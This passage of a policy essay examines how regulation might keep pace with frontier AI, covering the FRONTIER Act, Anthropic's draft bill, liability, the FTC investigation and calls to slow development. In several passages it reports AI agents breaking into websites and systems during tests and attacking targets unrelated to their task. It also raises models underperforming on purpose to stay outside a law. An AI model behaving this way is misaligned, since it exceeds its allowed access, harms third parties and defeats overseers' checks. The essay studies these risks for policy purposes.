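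Others may worry that the proposal would favor established AI companies. The head of one leading AI company proposed it, and *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it. The established companies would supply most of the money and help write the first tests. Even without bad intentions, they might define safety as whatever they already do, and a newcomer would have to copy their procedures at its own expense.

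The plan offers some protection against this. Start-ups and university laboratories would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier, and any organisation with a frontier model would qualify on the same terms as Google. Open-source developers would have a seat on the board. Exempting small developers spares them the cost, but it doesn't address the risk that the largest companies will write lenient tests for themselves. The body's own secret tests are the better safeguard against that risk, but they would be introduced only in the later stage.

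### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress would put something close to a regulatory market into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check whether a developer is doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

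Only the very largest companies would have to hire a licensed verifier. The requirement would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly audit by an outsider, who would not need a licence. This partly answers the fear that regulation favours incumbents, because incumbents would carry most of the burden. However, a rich start-up could spend $20 billion on a very powerful model and escape the verifiers because it had little revenue. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

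The bill doesn't prescribe any particular test. An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep those methods up to date. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke the licence if technical change makes the methods obsolete, or if models that the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, a verifier can keep its licence by proving that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a strong reason to document problems in writing.

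Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, praises the bill for this flexibility and for the threat of revocation, and argues that competing verifiers will keep pace with the science. The weak point is the standard they would all apply, which accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a sensible way to think about a decision, but two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An official who wanted to revoke a verifier's licence for leniency would have to defend one estimate against another.

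Verifiers would get good access. The developer must give them unredacted records and let them examine its systems and talk to its staff. Their work covers internal deployment as well as public releases. At least every six months, they report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. If they decide that an earlier favourable report no longer holds, they have seven days to say so. If they find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

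The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. Hassabis's body would at first lack this kind of public power, which FINRA has behind it.

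When a report finds less urgent problems, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the under secretary receives the result within 30 days of the original report. The bill sets fines for withholding access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but lists no fine for declining to follow a verifier's advice. The under secretary would also write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year, and these requirements might fill part of this gap.

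The scheme would also be slow to start. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers could then wait up to a year after the first suitable licence before hiring a verifier. The first report might follow six months later, two years after the law passed. Developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. A separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours could start earlier.

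The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take on the work, since a single failure could bankrupt a small organisation. But Hadfield and Clark blamed the failure of the credit rating agencies on the combination of legal immunity and missing oversight. The FRONTIER Act keeps the immunity but adds oversight, so the scheme depends heavily on the competence of the under secretary's office.

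By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and its authors no longer agreed about it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but ten days later *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted that the full text had still not been published. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Ted Lieu, one of their new leaders in the House, is drafting his own testing and audit bill, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

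### Anthropic's draft

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, is a version of this approach without licences. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. No other agency could intervene.

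Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but was surprised that it had no licensing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's explanation that without licences, evaluators will compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Hadfield and Clark designed their licences to prevent this competition to be lenient, so it is odd that a draft from Clark's own company has no licensing. Bullock thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other ways, because it would keep auditors at work continuously and spell out their access to information more clearly.

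Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the critics within days. His statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Bullock thinks this makes some sense for anyone who doubts that a president would use the power fairly. Anthropic has reason to doubt it after the export controls in June. Mowshowitz objects that in an emergency the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards, especially as its only source of information from inside the company may be an evaluator the developer chose.

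### The states

California, New York and Illinois acted before Congress did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging agreement among state laws and bills of this kind, which centre on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see what a company has promised, but someone still has to check whether the promise is adequate and whether the company keeps it. The federal proposals would give that job to auditors and verifiers.

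The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier draft by the same two members to be the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. In the November outline, Trahan gives way on this point and would let stricter state laws stand.

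The change matters for keeping pace because a state could still tighten its own rules on verifiers if the federal ones went out of date and Congress was too divided to fix them. The technology industry objects that developers would face dozens of different regimes. Broadband Breakfast cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, though probably few of those concerned frontier models.

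Licensed verifiers might make such differences easier for developers to manage. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators licensed by several governments, each of which sets its own required outcomes. A developer would then pick one regulator approved by every government it cared about, and go through one set of checks instead of many. They had countries in mind, but the same arrangement could work for California and Illinois if both states accepted the same verifiers.

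## The case that any regulator will fall behind

Whether a public agency or a licensed private verifier does the checking, government officials would have to decide which developers the rules cover, which dangers count and how long a check may take. Sceptics expect officials to get these decisions wrong or make them too late. Some base their case on the technology, some on the limits of national power, and some on the harm caused by delay. Several also want more oversight than their conclusions might suggest.

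### Rules written for one technique

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. This was convenient for lawmakers, as Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). "Scaling laws" roughly predict how well a model will perform from the computing power and data used to train it. Officials could therefore estimate a model's performance before it was built, track the scarce chips needed to build it, and leave smaller companies alone. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

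Then developers found that a model gives better answers if it works through a problem for longer before replying. This takes computing power during inference, when someone uses the model, and a training threshold doesn't count it. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how long each one works on a question. Caputo argues that the Act's threshold would capture such gains only if officials read its wording about training very loosely. He also notes that the Act's extra duties apply to "models", while much of the danger may come from agents and other systems that developers build around them.

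In the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht sees a pattern in this. EU legislators had only just added general-purpose models to the AI Act when developers shifted to inference. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also relied on computing thresholds, and Leicht thinks it would have been hard to identify the frontier with them a year later.

He doubts that officials could see the next change coming. They might watch where computing power goes, but the best chips suit almost any kind of AI work, and nobody could have predicted the move to reasoning models from who owned the data centres. Research is also an unreliable guide, because outsiders sometimes learn of a breakthrough only when it appears in a product. Officials could instead wait for visible effects on jobs, growth or safety. But a small technical improvement might suddenly make models far more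 useful or dangerous, and the evidence would arrive after the best moment to act. This is Collingridge's dilemma, with very little time between the stage when effects are hard to predict and the stage when they are hard to control.

Leicht also considers laws that would take effect only once models reached a stated level of ability. If a panel of experts decided when that had happened, companies would not know whether the law would apply to them. If the law named a test, developers could train their models to do well on it, or have them underperform on purpose to stay outside the law. Politicians would also get little credit for passing a law that had no effect for years.

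Computing thresholds have become outdated, but a regulator doesn't have to rely on them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model based on other evidence and must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expects the computing threshold to matter most in practice, since an office with few staff needs a simple cut-off. Regulating the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, also avoids the problem, because a company that spends $10 billion on AI is easy to find, whatever techniques it uses.

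It is harder to say in advance what such a company must test for. Bennett's answer was to keep the tests out of law and let supervisors change them as they learn. That would avoid the obsolete rules that worry Leicht, but it would create some of the uncertainty he considers intolerable for companies.

Officials also tend not to update their rules. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated, and another 17% only once. The figure is less damning than it looks, because some rules, such as those against fraud, may not need updating, though a rule about how to test a language model probably does. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, blames the lack of updates on the many procedures agencies must follow to change a rule. Agencies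 increasingly avoid formal rulemaking and turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to scrutinise.

### What a national regulator cannot reach

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. He doubts that they can regulate the development of ever more capable models, and argues that no regulatory design can remove three constraints on doing so.

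One argument that any regulator will fall behind is that AI development is hard to verify. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, so inspectors have places to visit and stocks to count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and large trials on animals or people are difficult to hide. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to verify. A data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, the main methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

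National self-interest is another obstacle to regulation. Koonin compares AI with greenhouse gases, where countries signed the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements but fell far short of them because the costs came early and the benefits were distant and shared. He expects AI agreements to be weaker still, since a country that complied might lose military strength as well as money. Closed societies could also cheat without being detected more easily than open ones, whose compliance would be publicly visible.

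The last constraint is that AI is useful. Limiting it would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, drug discovery and weather forecasts, whereas few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons. Koonin doubts that any government could resist for long the doctors, farmers and software developers who want AI's benefits.

He applies the same reasoning to bank-style supervision. Banks need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives supervisors leverage over them. A laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download, and thousands of developers elsewhere would never have been supervised.

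This is a strong argument against expecting one country to control what the whole world builds, but a much weaker one against a domestic regulator. Koonin doesn't really use it against domestic regulation. He would require laboratories operating in the United States to document their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He also sees merit in examiners who can demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. His position is close to what Wills and Bennett want, but without their hope that it would settle matters in other countries.

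The threat to move abroad also seems weaker than Koonin suggests. A developer that left would still want American customers, and a government can close its market to foreign models, as Hassabis proposes. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign nationals lost access even if they lived in the United States. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it switched the models off for everyone. The US government evidently has some leverage over developers even without charters or deposit insurance.

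Publication is the more serious problem, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until mid-2026, said on the Law Disrupted podcast episode *Inside White House AI Policy* that such models are already very close to the frontier. The smaller that gap is, the less a regulator gains by restricting the leading companies. It could still get some warning if a dangerous ability appeared first in a model its staff had seen.

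### The cost of waiting for approval

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that advanced models might have to be proven safe before release, like drugs. The administration soon backed away from the idea. In July, White House adviser Krishnan told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He argued that an agency whose approval required a team of lawyers would put "sand in the gears" of progress.

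The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the fullest version of this argument. The FDA approved the first beta blocker, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites expert estimates that such delays cost thousands of lives a year. Officials had little reason to hurry, because the public blames them when an approved drug does harm, but nobody can name the patients an earlier approval would have saved. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do more damage, because it would hold up medicine, security and every other use at once. Large companies would survive the wait, but start-ups and university laboratories might not.

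RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) describes software from Harrison.ai that can identify 124 findings on a chest X-ray abroad but is authorised for only five in the United States. That is a large difference for doctors and patients, but the count alone doesn't show how accurate the software is on the other 119, which a regulator would want to know.

The essay also raises al-Qarih's objection about timing, comparing the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months an AI model lasts. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes the company's own research as well as the FDA's review. A 30-day review, the period in both Hassabis's plan and the American AI Security Act, would take up roughly 7% to 10% of a model's useful life on the essay's own numbers, which is a real loss but would hardly leave the model obsolete.

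Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would spare small developers most of the burden, but small firms that build products on the largest models would still have to wait for those models. Even under a short deadline, officials who fear being blamed for a disaster more than for a delay will tend to ask for more time. People who are not allied with the industry also oppose copying the FDA directly. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, find several reasons to think that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if it were applied without changes.

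### Laws that need not keep pace

Most sceptics would rather use law that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Dickinson, who makes the most thorough case for this, argues that courts' existing rules on negligence, contracts and fraud are general enough to deal with AI. If a model causes damage, a judge can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. What counts as reasonable will change as people learn more about AI, and no legislature has to define a frontier model or choose a threshold. The pacing problem largely disappears, because judges start from the harm and then examine the conduct that led to it.

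Liability could also give insurers a role. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who proposes private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts. A developer that might have to pay for accidents would want insurance, and an insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it until it improved. Insurers can revise their terms at each policy renewal, much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

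Existing agencies could do some of the work as well. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, asks Congress to regulate what AI systems do rather than how developers build them. He says that laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws and product recall powers already apply. He thinks these will cover most harms, so he also wants a temporary ban on new AI rules while policymakers learn which problems need special treatment. Leicht has doubts about comprehensive rules but opposes such a ban because the government might suddenly need to act.

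Finally, companies could make voluntary commitments. Thierer places these under "soft law", a loose group of methods that includes codes of conduct, technical standards and private certification. The parties can revise such arrangements as soon as they agree on a change. Krishnan favours one in which the few companies whose models are unusually good at hacking show those models to the government a few days before release, so that officials can protect power grids and banks. He likes Hassabis's standards body for a similar reason, and compares it to the film industry's system of rating its own movies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* favours letting standards grow out of practice, but admits that this is slower and messier than licensing.

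Events in 2026 undermined the voluntary approach. The president's June order described the government's review of models as voluntary and ruled out treating it as a licence. The export controls on Anthropic followed within weeks, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes drug-style approval but concludes that the result may be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA must give reasons and follow a procedure set by Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an unpublished standard. He wants Congress to write a narrow statute. Krishnan defends the intervention and sees no contradiction between opposing red tape and protecting critical systems. But if governments will intervene anyway when a model alarms them, keeping the arrangements informal mostly removes the procedural safeguards.

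### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The clearest test of an existing agency began in the summer of 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC has no special law on AI, but it can sue any company for unfair or deceptive practices. The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that it has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data.

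The FTC's investigation concerns incidents that came to light from July onwards, in which AI agents got into websites and computer systems during tests. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC made the investigation public on 30 September, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company.

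In some ways this supports the sceptics. The FTC could ask its questions without anyone first deciding whether the agents were "models" or "systems", or how much computing power had gone into them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should pay for the damage if they instruct an agent to run a security test and it hacks somebody. The investigation may also change behaviour before it concludes. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

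The FTC still started late, and it depended on others to learn what had happened. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. Infobae adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes slow to notify the authorities, and that a presidential task force that Ferguson helps lead ordered every AI company to report safety incidents immediately. The FTC could act under its general powers without new rules, but the government still needed this order, which is very like a new rule, to find out when to act.

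State officials have also used general law. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer law works well for cases like this, where the product is on sale and the victims can be identified, but it is less useful when a company makes no misleading promises and the danger comes from a model the public has never used.

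### When the harm is too large to pay for

Liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them. This works only if the company can pay, so the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, which are the ones that most worry supporters of regulation. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though everyone else would gain far more.

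A law could make developers buy insurance, but insurers have limited funds too and would probably cap their cover well below the cost of a catastrophe. They also set prices from past claims, and AI has produced no record of catastrophic ones. To charge the right premium, an insurer would have to examine the models itself or trust what the developer said about them. It would face the same evaluation delay as a regulator, usually with no legal power to demand answers.

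Courts can compel a company to hand over documents, but normally only after someone has been hurt and has worked out whom to sue. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Leicht adds that liability works better for ordinary products than for agents, because it becomes unclear who is responsible when software acts with little instruction. Ferguson believes the logs show that the agents in the recent incidents were following instructions, so for him this problem does not yet arise, but a court would find it harder to assign blame if an agent were not following instructions.

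Even Thierer writes that precautionary limits are easiest to justify when a harm would be catastrophic, irreversible or a direct threat to life, and that existential risks need more immediate regulatory attention than other risks. Biological weapons and loss of control over AI, two of the four risks in Amodei's proposal, would seem to qualify if the danger is real. The disagreement over these two risks is then mainly about how likely they are, and much less about whether courts could deal with the harm afterward.

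### Oversight that lags

A regulator may still be useful even if it can't keep up with everything. Officials who don't understand the newest training method can check whether a company reports its incidents, protects its models from theft and follows its own safety plan. Those questions change much more slowly than the models. Leicht, who thinks nobody knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, supports reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, partly because they would help governments see where the technology is going. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing inexpensive, flexible standards as soft law first, then turning the ones that work into enforceable law.

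Partial oversight can do harm if people think it is more complete than it is. Koonin warns that documentation duties may turn into compliance theatre, and that a promise of complete control would produce an illusion of safety. For example, a model could pass an out-of-date test, and its users might then trust it more than if it had never been tested. A regulator with only partial oversight would do better to publish what it has and has not checked than to issue a general certificate of safety.

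## The case for slowing development to a speed that can be overseen

The pacing problem is a gap between the speed of AI development and the speed of regulation, and the companies choose how fast they develop AI. The sceptics mostly treat that speed as something regulators have to live with. Tekla Emborg argued on Verfassungsblog in December 2023 that it is a choice, at a time when EU legislators were discussing how to make oversight faster. Industry lobbyists called slower development impossible or strategically foolish, and she thought policymakers were giving up a useful option by dismissing it. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that the pace was too fast, though people who want to slow down disagree about what should slow, and when.

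### Slowing everything

The simplest proposal is to slow the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do this by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

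Others would ban the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation.

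A general slowdown requires less judgement from a regulator than any other kind, because officials don't have to decide which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can reliably make that decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes their view that case-by-case regulation would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". However, a general slowdown also delays harmless and useful work.

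### Stopping when a danger appears

A conditional halt disrupts development less, since developers continue at full speed until a specified problem arises. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which frontier developers would pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

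OpenAI did something like this in 2026, when it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a conditional halt can begin only once someone recognises that its condition has been met, and this one came late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. A rule to stop if agents escape would have been broken for about two months before anyone knew it applied.

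### Making the developer wait

Hinton proposes that a company should have to convince a regulator before it releases a model, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would also change what "keeping pace" means, because the release would wait until the regulator was convinced.

Suppose developers finish six frontier models a year and a regulator can review four. If developers can release models without approval, the number of released but unreviewed models grows by two each year. If they must wait for approval, four models come out each year and the other two join a queue. The regulator works no faster, but people outside the companies use only models it has reviewed.

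The FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, but during the three-year wait nobody could sell Americans one that the agency had not reviewed. It fell far behind the drug industry's schedule, yet it kept pace in the sense that it had reviewed every drug it allowed to be sold. When an agency must approve products before they are sold, its delays may seriously harm patients and companies, and the question becomes how much delay is acceptable. An unfinished review can't let a dangerous product through unless officials give in to pressure from the backlog and approve applications they have barely read.

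The comparison with medicines and aircraft breaks down because a company can use an AI model internally while the model awaits approval, including to develop its successor. An airliner awaiting certification doesn't carry passengers or help design the next airliner. If the burden of proof applies only to public release, the most important use of a new model may begin as soon as the company starts waiting for approval.

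Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop further ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

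Even if AI research became so fast that building a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, each built with help from the one before. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. Such a limit would have little effect on developers who release a new model every few months, as they do now, but would greatly slow a company whose models had started to redesign themselves every week.

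This is why Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the waiting periods "too fast". He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and the arithmetic supports him. For oversight, the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the number of days. A developer has a reason to stall under a fixed deadline like the American AI Security Act's, but would have good reason to help if the agency could extend the wait until it had finished its work.

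### Who wants to slow down

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and numbered more than 1,300 by September.

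The statement is more cautious than its reputation suggests. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it warns that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace, but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

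Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably in the summer of 2026, and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He thinks that an extra year or two to make models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

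His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

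Other company heads replied within hours or days. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed and wrote that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis thought the direction was right but that details still had to be worked out. In these replies, only Altman made a firm promise, to admit evaluators, and none of the three promised to slow his own company.

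President Trump refused. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and said that whoever wins AI, wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to unveil an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". Six executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed it and agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of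 accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

Since then Anthropic has slowed a little on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. That is a fair question, since Anthropic asked for a pause mechanism in June.

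### Whoever slows down loses their place

Each company might prefer that everyone move slowly but still race because it can't trust the others to slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the result is that companies and countries each move faster than any of them thinks wise. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer, and its investors have put in money expecting it to move fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

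The objection is just as serious between countries. Amodei puts the American companies six to twelve months ahead of China at most. Anthropic's six-week delay is a tenth to a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day wait for every generation of models would be a quarter to a half of it each time. The "extra year or two" he hopes for is at least as long as the whole lead. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an American slowdown on that scale would put them ahead, which is why he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips at the same time.

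China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express article sees a contradiction in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. It draws on a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the conditions, both countries may pause, both may race, or the trailing country may sprint while the leader pauses. The article thinks Amodei's plan assumes the last case. In the model, the trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. A model with two players and four quantities can't settle what Beijing would do, but it gives a reason to share evidence of accidents with China.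 Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way around the race between AI companies that doesn't, at first, require anyone to slow down. Each company would publish who has the authority to stop a project, who answers for letting it continue, and how long it took to build and to check each system. One company could do this next week without giving away technical secrets or losing ground to competitors. Later, a contract could give an outsider the power to stop a project, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. The paper examines fifty older safeguards, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and finds that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

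That is encouraging, though a list of safeguards that caught on leaves out the first steps that led nowhere. The two numbers are more useful. If a company takes four months to build a model and six to check it, anyone can see that checking has fallen behind, and a regulator could ask the company to check faster or build more slowly. The public debate about pace currently has no such figures.

### Does racing make a country safer?

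*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the race objection, arguing that the case for dropping safeguards to beat a rival depends on three false premises. The paper is about deregulation, though, and its arguments work less well for a deliberate slowdown.

One premise of the case for racing is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gains very little. Amodei estimates the 2026 gap in months, while Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger, at least in pushing the frontier forward. Abiri's figure is a good argument against promises of permanent dominance but a weak one against the fear of losing next year, because a short lead also means that a country that slows down will be overtaken sooner.

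Another premise is that regulation holds back innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and much of the research he relies on is about environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. That finding may well apply to incident reports or outside audits, which cost a frontier company little compared with its computing bill. It can't apply to a speed limit such as a 90-day wait, which is meant to cause delay, so supporters of a slowdown have to defend the delay itself.

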